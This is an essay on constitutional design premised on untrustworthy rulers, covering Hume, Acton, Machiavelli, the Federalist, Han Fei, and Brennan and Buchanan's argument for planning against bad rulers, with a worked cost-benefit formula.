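# Constitutional design premised on the untrustworthiness of rulers

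## What it means to design a constitution for rulers who cannot be trusted

Constitutional design means deciding which offices a state will have, what powers each office carries and what its holder may not do. One long tradition holds that designers should build institutions as if the people who hold power will abuse it. This presumption of untrustworthiness is a planning rule, and a person can accept it while believing that most rulers are decent. The best-known version comes from Hume, who in 1741 endorsed the maxim, in *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, that a designer must suppose every man a knave. Writers often pair it with Lord Acton's 1887 remark that power tends to corrupt.

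Rome shows why decent rulers do not remove the need for constitutional limits. Between AD 96 and 180, five successive emperors, Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius, held absolute power and mostly used it well. Gibbon, in *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, whose first volume appeared in 1776, thought that the human race had never been happier or more prosperous. The empire lived partly on slave labour, which makes that claim doubtful, but Gibbon's interest was in how its rulers behaved. Marcus is the clearest example of restraint. When a general named Avidius Cassius rebelled against him in Syria and died, Marcus regretted losing the chance to turn an enemy into a friend, and he held the senate back from harsh measures against Cassius's supporters. No law required this leniency or prevented him from having them all killed.

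Roman subjects had very little protection when such a man changed, erred or died. Hadrian governed with moderation for most of his reign, but he put four leading senators to death at its start and turned cruel in his last illness. Marcus made his son Commodus co-emperor in 177, and nobody in Rome had the standing to overrule him if that was a mistake. When Marcus died three years later, Commodus kept the same army and powers, and he ruled as a tyrant until members of his own household had him strangled in 192. Gibbon concluded that everyone's happiness had depended on the character of one man. He called the senate and the laws "ideal restraints", meaning that they existed only as ideas. They could display an emperor's virtues but could not correct his vices. Subjects could not easily leave either, because the empire took up most of the world they knew, whereas a tyrant's victim in Gibbon's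 own Europe could cross a border.

### Rulers, offices, constitutions and abuse

A ruler is anyone whose decisions bind other people on behalf of a state. This includes kings, presidents, a majority in an assembly and a constable with a warrant. John Locke treated tyranny just as broadly in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He counted the Thirty at Athens and the board of ten at Rome as tyrants, along with the single tyrant of Syracuse. He thought that overstepping one's authority was no more excusable in a king than in a constable, and if anything worse, because people had trusted the king with more and he had better advice.

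An office is a position whose powers and duties come from rules, and which remains when its holder leaves. It separates the power from the person, and without that separation there is only the person to limit. Rome had nearly lost it under the emperors. Seneca, Nero's tutor and adviser, wrote in *On Clemency*, an essay for the young emperor, that emperor and state had long ago grown together so closely that separating them would injure both.

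The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* describes a constitution, in a minimal sense, as the set of norms that create and structure a government's power and may also limit it. Every state has a constitution in this sense, even one whose only constitutional rule grants all power to a king called Rex. The entry contrasts Rex with Regina, who has all of his powers except the power to legislate on religion, which makes hers a limited government in its simplest form. For the limit to be effective, it must be hard for her to remove. It would be doubtful that the ban limited Regina at all if she could lift it whenever she liked, but it would look much more like a limit if she first had to persuade two thirds of her subjects. Lawyers call making norms hard to change in this way entrenchment. The norms don't have to be in a single written document (Britain's are not), and some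 are conventions that no court enforces.

Abuse of power is the use of an office for private ends or beyond its authority. Locke included both in his account of tyranny, which he defined as "the exercise of power beyond right" and explained as using power for one's own separate advantage instead of for the good of the governed. An official can do one without the other. A judge who takes money to decide a case, but decides it in a way the law allows, has used the office for private ends without exceeding its powers. In an example from Locke, an officer with a valid warrant to arrest a man in the street breaks into the man's house to serve it. The officer may only want to do the job, but Locke still held that the householder may resist him as he would a thief. A definition that covered only selfish motives would leave out the officer's conduct. It would also be hard to apply, since motives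 are difficult to see, while the limits of an office are usually written down.

### Selection, punishment and limitation

People who fear bad rulers can try to select better ones, punish bad conduct afterwards, or limit what any ruler can do. Most states do some of each.

Selecting good rulers is the oldest approach. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that from Plato to Marx the basic problem of politics had been who should rule, and that Plato's answer was "the best". The emperors before Marcus followed roughly this approach, each adopting a man he thought able and making him his heir. This produced four good successors in a row, but luck played a larger part than that record suggests. The empress Plotina may have invented Trajan's adoption of Hadrian, and Hadrian's own first choice was a pleasure-loving nobleman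 who died before he could succeed him. The practice ended when Marcus made his son his heir.

Even a close observer can misjudge a candidate. Seneca knew Nero as well as anyone did, and in an essay addressed to him in about AD 55 or 56, he argued that Nero would not change, because a false character soon gives way to the true one and Nero's goodness was inborn. As evidence, he described how the prefect Burrus had pressed Nero to sign the death warrants of two brigands, and Nero had cried out that he wished he had never learned to write. In 59 Nero had his mother killed, and in 65 he ordered Seneca to kill himself. The essay is poor evidence of what Seneca privately believed, since he was partly flattering his pupil, and ancient writers claim that Nero had already poisoned his stepbrother by the time it was written. But such flattery makes it even harder to select good rulers. The people best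 placed to judge a ruler often have the strongest reasons to praise him, and a candidate who wants power has every reason to look merciful until he has it.

When punishment works, it works by making rulers afraid. Seneca appealed to this fear when he warned that a cruel ruler lives with the threat of poison one day and the sword the next, and that his own guards may turn on him. Palace conspirators did kill Caligula and Domitian, but as Gibbon observed, they struck at the tyrant and left the emperor's powers as they were. After Caligula's death the senate tried for two days to act as the government of a free republic, but the palace guard had already settled on Claudius. Nero's fall did far more damage, since four emperors died by the sword within eighteen months and rival armies fought over the succession. Punishment also comes after the harm, and a ruler who expects to die in bed, or who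 controls the courts, may not feel threatened at all. Lawful punishment, by trial, impeachment or the loss of an election, works much better, but it depends on a limit already being in place, because the ruler must be unable to dismiss the judges or cancel the vote.

A limit attaches to the office, so Regina may not legislate on religion whether she is devout, cynical or mad. The tradition relies mainly on limits because selection and punishment can both fail without warning. A bad character can stay hidden until the person has power, and nobody learns that the threat of punishment has failed until the damage is done. Anyone can inspect a limit beforehand by looking at what the office may do and imagining the worst possible person in it. Popper wanted to put this exercise at the centre of political theory. NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023) quotes the question he proposed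 in place of "who should rule?", which is how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

A breach of a limit is often visible too, as when a president stays on after a term ends, but not always. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, took the powers of the republic but kept its senate and vocabulary. He expected the Romans to accept servitude if he respectfully assured them that they were still free, and Gibbon thought he had judged them correctly.

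Limits on rulers also have a drawback, since they restrain good rulers as well as bad ones. Locke recognized this in the chapter on prerogative in the *Second Treatise of Government*, where he allowed the executive to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against it, such as by pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He wrote that a good prince cannot have too much of this power. Yet he also explained an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to the liberties of their people. The people let a good prince go beyond the law because they can see that he does it for their benefit. His successor cites this as a precedent, claims the same power as a right of the office and uses it against them. The people must then recover the old limit through contest and sometimes through disorder. If Locke is right, a good ruler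 who is free to go beyond the law unintentionally leaves his subjects less safe under the next one.

At least one modern king gave up absolute power without much pressure. The Los Angeles Times' 1998 report *Bhutanese King Modernizes With Caution* describes Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan as "a people's king" who was also his own prime minister and set the nation's agenda. He began a series of constitutional reforms in 2001, and *Law and Justice in Bhutan*, a review of a book on the resulting constitution, attributes the move to democracy to the king's carefully argued case and not to popular demand. He abdicated in 2006, and the written constitution followed in 2008. Whether he was a good king is open to dispute, since tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking Bhutanese became refugees during his reign. That dispute is a reason for limits, because people who think an absolute king unjust have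 nobody else in the state to turn to. Subjects elsewhere can also hardly count on their ruler choosing to limit himself.

### Abuse, error and disagreement

Rulers can do harm through honest error as well as through abuse. In AD 58 Nero proposed to abolish taxes, a well-meant but unworkable idea that came to nothing. An emperor who carried out such a plan could have ruined the state without pursuing any private end or exceeding the powers of his office. Locke allowed for such errors. He wrote that princes are men like others, and he thought that the people tolerated small lapses in a ruler who plainly cared for the public good.

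A ruler and her critics can disagree about the limits on her power even when neither side is lying or stupid. Suppose Regina orders all shops to close on Sundays. She argues that the decree does not concern religion because its purpose is a common day of rest. Her critics reply that Sunday is the Sabbath, so she has broken the one limit on her power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two readings as about equally plausible. People who agree about what the limit means can still disagree about what is good, for instance about whether a shared day of rest is worth the lost trade.

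The remedies differ accordingly. A ban on gifts to officials helps stop them from pursuing private ends, but it does nothing about an honest ruler with a bad plan. Expert advice helps reduce such mistakes, though it does little to stop a corrupt ruler. Some limits guard against abuse, error and disagreement together. If a law needs the consent of a second body, its members can refuse the law because it is corrupt or foolish, or because they disagree with its aims. A fixed term removes a ruler whether he was corrupt, incompetent or committed to unpopular ideals, and nobody has to prove which. This is very useful in practice because a ruler accused of abuse can usually plead an honest mistake or say that the critics merely have other values.

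So there are reasons to limit rulers besides distrust. Someone convinced that nearly all rulers are honest might see little point in the ban on gifts but would still have reason to want the second body and the fixed term.

### The main texts and their dates

Plato wrote the *Laws* in the mid-fourth century BC, and Aristotle wrote the *Politics* a little later. Polybius, a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage, wrote the *Histories* in the second century BC. Machiavelli worked on his *Discourses on Livy* in the 1510s. Locke's *Second Treatise* came out in 1689, Hume's essay "Of the Independency of Parliament" in 1741 and Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* in 1748. The American founders drafted their constitution in 1787, and Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended it in *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788. Acton wrote his line about power in a letter of 1887. The modern branch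 is constitutional economics, which applies economics to the choice of constitutional rules. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock published its founding work, *The Calculus of Consent*, in 1962, and Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan followed with *The Reason of Rules* in 1985.

Locke could accept a king who was personally immune from punishment, because no king could overturn the laws by "his single strength" and the people could resist the officers who carried out his unlawful orders. A person who commands many AI systems might need no such officers and might hold no office that a constitution could limit. That possibility reopens the question of what would protect everyone else if that person changed, made a mistake or died.

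## What Hume's maxim and Acton's dictum claim

Hume's line about knaves and Acton's line about power do not make the same point. Hume was advising people who design governments, while Acton was telling a fellow historian how to judge dead popes, and he proposed no institution at all. At least four different claims go under their names:

1. Designers should build a constitution as if whoever holds power will abuse it (the design rule).
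2. Holding power makes people worse (the causal claim).
3. Bad people are likelier than others to seek power or to get it (the selection claim).
4. When it is unclear whether a powerful person did wrong, the doubt should count against that person (the burden of proof).

Any one of these claims could be true while the other three were false. Suppose that officials are as honest as everyone else, that office never changes them, and that an accused official deserves the same benefit of the doubt as anyone. The design rule could still hold. Giving one official the only key to the treasury would be a bad idea, because a few people in any large group will steal and one of them will eventually hold that key.

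The causal claim could be true of an office that needs no safeguards. The secretary of a village gardening club may grow bossy after a few years, but if the worst she can do is give someone a shady plot, a committee to watch her would cause more trouble than it prevented. If members take turns in the post, it doesn't attract bad people, and if most complaints come from members who wanted the sunny plot, a complaint is weak evidence against her. The selection claim could be true of a post with a grand uniform, which might attract vain people without making anyone vainer. The club could address that by filling the post by lot, without changing its powers.

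The burden of proof can fall on rulers even if they are no worse than their subjects, because they control the archives, the police and the witnesses. A lack of evidence against them means little when they could have destroyed it. A besieged city might be right to give an ordinary, decent general unlimited command and still require him to account for the grain afterwards.

The two claims support each other. If power corrupts people, or attracts corrupt ones, bad rulers will be more common and Hume's design rule will matter more. Psychologists have gathered evidence on Acton's causal claim, but Hume's rule does not depend on that claim.

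### Hume on honour and party

Hume credited earlier political writers with the maxim that a constitution's designer should suppose each man to care only for his private interest, and should use that interest to make him serve the public. Otherwise, they argued, people would have only their rulers' goodwill to protect their liberties and possessions, which amounted to "no security at all". Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that it could be true in politics and false in fact.

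Hume gave two explanations. The first is that men are more honest in private than in public, and will go further for a party than for themselves. Honour restrains a man who acts alone, because he fears what others will think of him. In a party he can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves it, and he soon learns to despise what the other side thinks. The second explanation is majority voting. If 51 members of a senate of 100 follow their own interest, the senate will vote as if it had no honest members, however upright the other 49 are. This explanation depends on Hume's claim that self-interest will always sway the majority, which he made in passing and didn't argue for. If only 30 members were selfish, the honest ones would win.

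The point about parties fits the maxim awkwardly. A man who will do more for his party than for himself is not pursuing only his private interest, and he may be generous and brave while he votes to ruin his opponents. In "Of the First Principles of Government", Hume observed that men in a faction neglect honour and morality to serve it, yet show a very stubborn sense of justice when the faction stands for some point of right. He thought the same social disposition produced both. If so, designers have to guard against loyalty as well as greed, and a ban on bribes addresses only greed. Hume accordingly advised designers to look at groups, and to ask whether the division of power makes the separate interest of each court and each order of men agree with the public's.

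The economist Erik Matson, in The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, considers this the best of three defences of the maxim. Another is Friedrich Hayek's suggestion that politics favours the unscrupulous, which is the selection claim. The third is an argument for worst-case design (choosing rules by how they perform under bad rulers) from Brennan and Buchanan, who worried about how much harm even a few knaves in high office could do. Matson's example is the Jacobins of the French Revolution, who were so sure they embodied the people that they executed their less radical allies along with their opponents.

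Matson seems right about what Hume meant, but the argument from party applies to fewer rulers than the maxim does. It gives a reason to distrust assemblies and ministries. A designer would need a different reason to limit a ruler like Marcus Aurelius, who did not need a party's approval.

Hume then turned to the House of Commons, which seemed to refute him. It alone could grant the king money, and the royal veto had become little more than a formality, so it could have attached conditions to every grant and taken the Crown's powers one after another. If bodies of men always seize what they can, it should have done so already. Hume answered that the members' private interests restrained the House as a whole. The Crown had many offices to give away, and with these, and the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house", it could always win enough votes to keep the old constitution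 safe. Critics called this corruption. Hume accepted the word, though he rejected outright bribery, and he maintained that the constitution could not survive without some influence of this kind.

Although Hume's essay begins by supposing every man a knave, the constitution it describes needs some honest members. Hume also admitted that nobody could determine the right amount of power for the Crown, because the same powers are too great for an able and ambitious king and too small for a weak one. He thought republics had an advantage here, since the members of different large assemblies are on average about equally able and virtuous.

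### Machiavelli and the American founders

Machiavelli had presented a similar rule as a fact about people in *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*. He wrote that whoever founds a state and gives it laws must assume that all men are bad and will act on their evil inclinations whenever they are free to. If they behave well for a while, he argued, some hidden cause is restraining them, and time will reveal it.

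His example is the Roman nobility after the city expelled its kings, the Tarquins. While the Tarquins lived, the nobles feared that the common people, if mistreated, would side with the exiled family, so they treated the people kindly and seemed to have given up their natural arrogance. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles insulted and injured the people in every way they could. After much disorder the Romans created the tribunes, officers with enough authority to stand between the people and the senate and to restrain the nobles as fear of the Tarquins had.

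Machiavelli's nobles had been hostile all along and stopped hiding it when they no longer had a reason to. He therefore accepted the rule of designing for untrustworthy rulers without the claim that power corrupts them, and the difference matters in practice. If power slowly corrupts decent people, a short term of office may end before they do much damage, but it gives no such protection against someone who was only waiting for the chance.

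Machiavelli's claim that men never behave well unless compelled is hard to test as a theory of human nature, because he can attribute any good behaviour to a restraint that nobody has noticed yet. It is also hard to reconcile with his concession that laws are unnecessary where people behave well without them. The claim is more defensible as advice to constitutional designers, because good conduct under one set of circumstances is weak evidence of good conduct under another. The nobles' kindness, for example, gave the commons very little evidence of how they would be treated once the Tarquins were gone.

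The American founders shared some of this suspicion, but they refused to assume universal vice. Alexander Hamilton had borrowed Hume's maxim as a young pamphleteer. In 1788, critics of the plan to have the Senate approve the president's appointments objected that a president could buy the senators with offices. Hamilton replied in *The Appointing Power of the Executive*, the 76th paper of *The Federalist*, that to suppose everyone venal was "little less an error" than to suppose everyone upright. Like Hume, he used the House of Commons as his example. He thought its reputation for venality was largely deserved, but argued that a large share of its members were independent and public-spirited, and that it often overruled the king. Even so, he did not rely on the senators' integrity alone, and pointed out that the Constitution barred them from taking any civil office that Congress had created,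 or made better paid, during their term.

In *Federalist, no. 55*, Madison answered critics who thought that a House of Representatives with only 65 members could easily turn against the public. He granted that people are depraved enough to warrant some distrust, but said they also have qualities that justify some confidence, and that a republic depends on these qualities more than any other form of government does. If people were as bad as the critics claimed, he argued, only despotism could keep them from destroying one another. His evidence was the Congress that had run the war of independence. It was smaller than the new House would be, it met in secret and the people had not elected it, yet it had not betrayed them. Machiavelli might have answered that fear of the British army kept Congress loyal to the people, just as fear of the Tarquins had made the Roman nobles treat the plebeians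 well.

In *The Federalist 57*, Madison wrote that a constitution should aim first to find rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then to take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold office. He listed several things that would tie representatives to the people, including gratitude and pride, but wrote that all of them would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections. He added that representatives would also be restrained by having to live under the laws they made.

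Hamilton and Madison were campaigning for the Constitution and had good reason to sound reassuring. But there is also a logical reason not to presume that everybody is untrustworthy at once. Hamilton's check on the president works only if some senators will refuse a bribe. If every senator would accept one, a corrupt president could simply bribe more of them. Designers can sometimes set selfish officials against each other, as Madison proposed to do with ambition, but selfish officials can also collude. It is therefore more sensible to assume that any given official may be a knave than that all of them are knaves working together, because no arrangement of offices could protect the public if they were.

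Madison could trust individuals without trusting crowds. Law & Liberty's *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness* points out that *The Federalist* describes people as behaving differently in groups than alone. Madison thought an Athenian assembly would have been a mob even if every citizen had been a Socrates.

### Acton's quarrel with Creighton

Acton wrote his dictum on 5 April 1887 in a letter to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who edited the *English Historical Review*. Acton had written a hostile review of two volumes of Creighton's history of the papacy, and the argument continues in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton complained chiefly that Creighton had described the popes of the later Middle Ages as tolerant and enlightened, although they had set up the Inquisition and run it for generations.

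A disagreement about method lay behind this. Creighton held that historians should not look down on people in authority from a "pinnacle of conscious rectitude". Acton took him to mean that popes and kings deserve a favourable presumption that ordinary people do not get. He replied that any presumption should go against the holders of power and increase with their power. Because no court had ever been able to try these men, he argued, historians had to judge them. He then wrote that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

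In context, Acton uses the causal claim to support a burden of proof. The word "tends" allows for exceptions, but "absolute power corrupts absolutely" doesn't, and it is false if Gibbon was right about Marcus Aurelius. Acton went on to say that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence and no authority. If that is true, their badness can't all come from holding office. This is close to the selection claim, although Acton did not explain how bad men come to be great. In a few lines he asserted or suggested three of the four claims, but not the design rule that people now quote him to support.

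Acton also gave Creighton a test case. A pope had persuaded an Italian government to put a price on the heads of some fugitives, presumably Protestants. When nobody claimed the reward, a papal minister, Charles Borromeo, wrote that the pope was growing impatient and hoped to hear soon of some brave deed. The Church later made Borromeo a saint, and Acton asked why historians should not call him an assassin.

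In his reply four days later, Creighton largely agreed with Acton about power but disagreed about the presumption. He accepted that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men", but disputed how to judge them. He argued that a ruler acts on behalf of an institution, and that wrongdoing for an institution, though still wrong, troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less than wrongdoing for private gain. Hume had said much the same about parties. Creighton thought that men who sincerely believed heresy to be a crime might be guilty of an intellectual mistake and not necessarily a moral one. He ended by asking whether hanging every statesman in Europe would improve matters.

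A generation after Acton's death, the historian Herbert Butterfield took up the quarrel in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), which criticized historians who judge the past by present standards. He treated Acton as the most thorough of them. He noticed that the dictum could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If absolute power corrupts whoever holds it, a corrupt pope did only what others would have done in his place. People normally judge a man less harshly for that, but Acton used the dictum as a reason to make no allowance at all.

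Butterfield's example was Napoleon, whom no government, law or fear of disapproval held back. Nobody knows whether the king of Prussia would have been more moderate with the same freedom, or whether the rest of us would. Butterfield also objected to Acton's advice to lean towards severity in doubtful cases. He thought this meant preferring injustice to the dead over the spread of lax ideas about morals.

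This is a strong objection to Acton as a judge, but it does little to weaken the design rule. Butterfield's account of Napoleon even supports the rule, because he attributes much of ordinary people's restraint to laws, institutions and the opinion of others. A designer can accept that without deciding how much Napoleon was to blame. The objection is also weaker when a presumption against the powerful leads only to an inquiry. An audit takes some of an honest minister's time and may hurt his pride, whereas Acton wanted to go from the presumption to a verdict.

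### Han Fei's middling ruler

Han Fei, a Chinese thinker of the third century BC, distrusted officials as much as Hume or Machiavelli did, but his distrust led him to a very different constitution. In chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, the collection of essays under his name, he asks whether order depends on a ruler's worth or on the power of his position. A critic objects that position serves a tyrant as well as a sage, and that giving it to a bad man is like giving wings to a tiger. Han Fei replies that great sages and great tyrants each appear perhaps once in a thousand generations. Nearly all rulers fall in between, and they can keep order if they hold on to the law and their position but will fall into disorder if they let go of them. He concludes that a state relying on law and position will have a thousand generations of order and one of chaos, while a state that waits for a sage will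 have the reverse.

Like Hume, Han Fei refused to depend on good rulers. But he designed government for the average ruler and accepted an occasional tyrant. He counted all generations equally, though a tyrant who wrecks the state in one may leave nothing for the next to govern.

Han Fei directed his suspicion mainly at the people around the throne. One of his chapters is titled "Treacherous, Larcenous, Murderous Ministers". Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, explains that Han Fei rejected both remedies for a bad king that other thinkers of the time discussed, abdication in favour of a worthier man and righteous rebellion. He even condemned the legendary heroes who had overthrown tyrants, as ministers who murdered their masters.

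This left no one to check the ruler, and according to Pines, Han Fei saw that the ruler's own inadequacy threatened his authority. His solution was for the ruler to do almost nothing personally and to let laws and procedures run the state. But as Pines observes, that moves the real power to the ministers, whom Han Fei trusted least. Han Fei's essays are not always consistent, and scholars dispute whether he meant to serve the ruler, the people or the bureaucracy. On any of these readings, the plan depends on a ruler of average ability choosing to leave most of his unlimited power unused, and nobody can stop him if he chooses to use it.

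### A saint on the throne

Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 that if angels governed, no controls on government would be necessary. Suppose everyone knows for certain that Regina, the queen who may not legislate on religion, is a saint and will always remain one. Which limits on her would still be worth having?

If a ruler were a saint, some constitutional limits would be unnecessary. She would need no ban on gifts, since no gift could sway her, and nobody would have to inspect her private accounts or prepare to impeach her for corruption. These limits rest entirely on the presumption that rulers are untrustworthy. But she couldn't read every report or watch every tax collector, so audits of the treasury and courts that hear complaints against officials should stay, and she would probably ask for them herself.

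A second body that must consent to Regina's laws would still catch honest mistakes, but it might not need a veto. If she always listens to good objections, a right to delay her laws and demand reasons would prevent many errors. Some people would still give her subjects a veto, whatever her character, because they think adults are entitled to a share in decisions about their common life even when someone kinder and wiser would decide for them. Others would happily let her decide.

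The ban on religious laws looks at least as important under a saintly ruler as under a selfish one. A selfish queen may not care what her subjects believe, but a saint who is convinced that heresy leads to damnation has a loving reason to suppress it, and no bribe or threat will stop her. Creighton raised this worry in his reply to Acton. He thought a clear and definite ideal of society was dangerous to those who had one, and gave the medieval Church and its Inquisition as the example.

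Rules about succession are the easiest to justify even under Regina, since she will die and her goodness will not pass to her heir. For the same reason, it would be risky to widen the powers of her office while she holds it. Her subjects could try to give her extra powers that lapse at her death, but Locke's account of good princes suggests that her successor might point to how well those powers had worked and ask to keep them.

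Outside the example, nobody could be certain that Regina was a saint. The Catholic Church formally investigated Borromeo's life before canonizing him, yet if Acton read the letter correctly, Borromeo had asked for murders.

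## The argument for planning against the worst ruler

Uncertainty about whether a future ruler will be good does not by itself justify planning for a bad one, because a limit that hampers ninety-nine good rulers to restrain one bad one may do more harm than it prevents. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, argue that designers should still lean towards the bad case. They published an earlier version of the argument in the *Economic Journal* in 1983.

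A constitution outlasts its writers, who can't know who will rule under it. Harm also grows faster than abuse, so a ruler who is worse than average adds more harm than one who is better by the same amount prevents. Designers should therefore judge rules by how they would work under a worse-than-average ruler.

Brennan and Buchanan compare planning against the worst ruler to hiring a builder. A customer who must pay a large sum in advance will ask about the builder's reputation, and won't hire him if he seems likely to cheat. Even if the customer thinks cheating is very unlikely, the customer's lawyer will draft the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover that possibility. Brennan and Buchanan add that the analogy does not prove that a contract is worth its cost, and few people would hire a lawyer for a job as small as a garden shed.

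### Rulers nobody has met

The framers of a constitution set terms for rulers they may never meet, including some not yet born. In New York's debate over the American Constitution, Melancton Smith argued that Congress would eventually become corrupt, and that it was therefore wise to have more checks than the present required. The law professor Adrian Vermeule cites this as an example of guarding against a danger that does not yet exist, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Risk* (2014).

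But limits can also outlast the reasons for them. The political theorist Jon Elster thinks annual elections to Parliament may have made sense in the eighteenth century but would not in the twenty-first. A designer can foresee neither future rulers nor the problems they will face, so a rule that does little harm now may do serious harm later.

A good method of selection can improve the odds of getting a good ruler, but Brennan and Buchanan doubt that it helps enough. They argue that if a government auctioned a monopoly, the people who meant to exploit it most fully would be among the highest bidders, and that political office likewise attracts those who most want power. This version of the selection claim seems too strong. Voters, unlike an auctioneer, can reject the keenest candidate, and some people want power in order to do good with it. Brennan and Buchanan accept that such people exist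 but doubt that many of them care enough to fight for office.

They also quote Hobbes, who thought that honest people must be on guard even if the wicked are few, because nobody can tell who the wicked are. In one of their examples, mildly generous people will cooperate with strangers only if they expect about nine in ten of those strangers to do the same. If they expect fewer, they protect themselves by acting as selfishly as everyone else. If officials are like this, a few knaves among them can make the rest behave worse.

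### Why the average ruler is a poor guide

Brennan and Buchanan explain why harm grows faster than abuse by imagining a group of monopolists. Half charge the most profitable price, and the other half, out of public spirit, charge only the competitive price. The best single guess of any one monopolist's price is halfway between the two.

That guess underestimates the harm. When a monopolist starts to hold back output, the first units lost are worth barely more to buyers than they cost to make. The next units are worth more, so the loss to society grows with the square of the output withheld. A monopolist who withheld half as much as a greedy one would do a quarter of the harm. The real average is half, because half of the monopolists do the full harm and the others do none. To get the right total from one imaginary monopolist, an economist would have to picture one who withholds about 71 per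 cent as much as the greedy ones do, which is more than the average monopolist withholds but less than the worst.

The same arithmetic works for rulers if the harm they do grows in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that self-seeking runs from 0 to 10 and that harm is its square. A ruler whose self-seeking is always 1 does harm of 1. Another ruler is at 0 nine times in ten and at 10 the rest. His self-seeking also averages 1, but his expected harm is one tenth of 100, or 10. A designer who wanted to plan for a ruler with constant self-seeking who does the same expected harm should set that constant at about 3.2, the square root of 10.

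Brennan and Buchanan call this "quasi-risk aversion". The citizens in their argument act as if they disliked risk, but only because they calculate the expected harm correctly. Leaning towards the worst case corrects the mistake of planning for the average ruler, so a designer who has already counted the bad rulers at their full weight should not add extra pessimism.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm rises with the square of self-seeking. If harm rises only in proportion to self-seeking, both rulers do an expected harm of 1, and there is no reason to guard against one more than the other. If harm levels off, the steady, petty ruler is worse. With a square root in place of the square, his expected harm is still 1, while the erratic ruler's is about 0.3. Some abuses may work like this. A ruler who has emptied the treasury can't empty it again, and thousands of officials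 demanding small daily bribes may impoverish a country more than one large-scale thief.

With other abuses, the harm plainly grows faster than the abuse itself. A ruler who jails one editor leaves others to report it, but one who jails them all and dismisses the judges removes the means of correcting whatever he does next. Erik Matson, writing in The Freeman, gives the example of a system that lets an energetic executive suspend the constitution. He thinks such a system would not survive a single ambitious demagogue.

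The argument may also underestimate good rulers. Brennan and Buchanan derive their asymmetry from the demand for ordinary goods and services, where each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. That fits taxation better than war. A rare leader who prevents a war may save as many lives as a tyrant takes, and a limit that stops the tyrant might stop that leader too. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, an article first published in *Constitutional Political Economy*, goes further and argues that all the existing defences of assuming self-interest fail, including the one based on increasing costs. The more modest conclusion that the premise holds for some powers and not for others seems right. The power to command the army deserves stricter limits than the power to license taxis, even if the same people would hold both.

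### When a limit is worth its cost

Brennan and Buchanan illustrate the drawbacks of limits on rulers with the proposal, widely discussed in the early 1980s, to amend the United States Constitution to require a balanced budget. The requirement would stop selfish politicians from running up debts, but it might also stop honest and far-sighted ones from steadying the economy in a slump. Whether to adopt it depends partly on how likely each kind of politician is to hold office.

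A little algebra shows how likely a bad ruler has to be. Let *p* be the chance of one. A limit costs *c* when the ruler is good. When the ruler is bad, he would do harm *H* without the limit, and the limit prevents a share *e* of it. The expected saving is *p* × *eH* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. The saving is larger when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *eH*).

If a limit does 10 units of harm under a good ruler and prevents half of a 1,000-unit harm under a bad one, it breaks even when the chance of a bad ruler is 10/510, or about 2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real constitution. The table shows how the break-even chance changes with different figures.

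| Case | *c* | *e* | *H* | The limit pays if the chance of a bad ruler exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Ten times the cost | 100 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 17% |
| A tenth of the effect | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 17% |
| A tenth of the harm | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 17% |
| All three changes | 100 | 0.05 | 100 | 95% |
| No effect at all | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | It never pays |

On the starting figures, a state that selected good rulers 97 times in 100 should still adopt the limit, so the design rule can hold even on an optimistic view of politicians. But certainty that some rulers will be bad is not enough to justify the limit. If one ruler in ten is bad, the limit is not worth adopting when its cost rises above about 56, when it prevents less than 9 per cent of the harm, or when the harm itself is below 180.

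A bad ruler here can be a fool as well as a knave. In the formula, *p* is fixed. But if distrustful rules make officials less trustworthy, an effect called crowding out, a limit is worth less than the formula implies.

Some opponents of the American Constitution ignored the odds of getting a bad ruler. One, writing as Brutus, held that the people should never authorize their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. Vermeule compares this to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin has some appeal when nobody can even guess at the odds, but it can lead to very large losses. It would favour a limit that caused a loss of 900 under every good ruler and halved a harm of 1,000 under a bad one, even if only one ruler in a million were bad. Brennan and Buchanan's argument does not lead to maximin, because their designer still weighs the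 chance of each kind of ruler.

### Vermeule on the risks of precaution

Vermeule criticizes what he calls precautionary constitutionalism, the view that the main aim of a constitution is to prevent the abuse of power. Vermeule (2015) argues in *Optimal Abuse of Power* that the best level of abuse is above zero. A shop could end shoplifting by searching every customer, but it would lose far more in trade than it saved in stock. Similarly, a state that tried to eliminate all official abuse might spend so much on inspectors and prosecutors that it had too little left for anything else. Vermeule points out in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* that Madison conceded in *Federalist* No. 41 that any power to do good can also be abused.

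A precaution can also leave the government too weak. Critics of the proposed American Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because rulers could use an army to seize power. Hamilton answered that the ban would invite invasion, and that a foreign conqueror would destroy liberty as surely as a domestic despot. Suppose, in the illustrative figures, that the ban adds a 1 per cent chance of an invasion that a good ruler with an army would have repelled, and that the invasion does a harm of 5,000. The expected harm under a good ruler rises from 10 to 60, and the break-even chance rises from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent.

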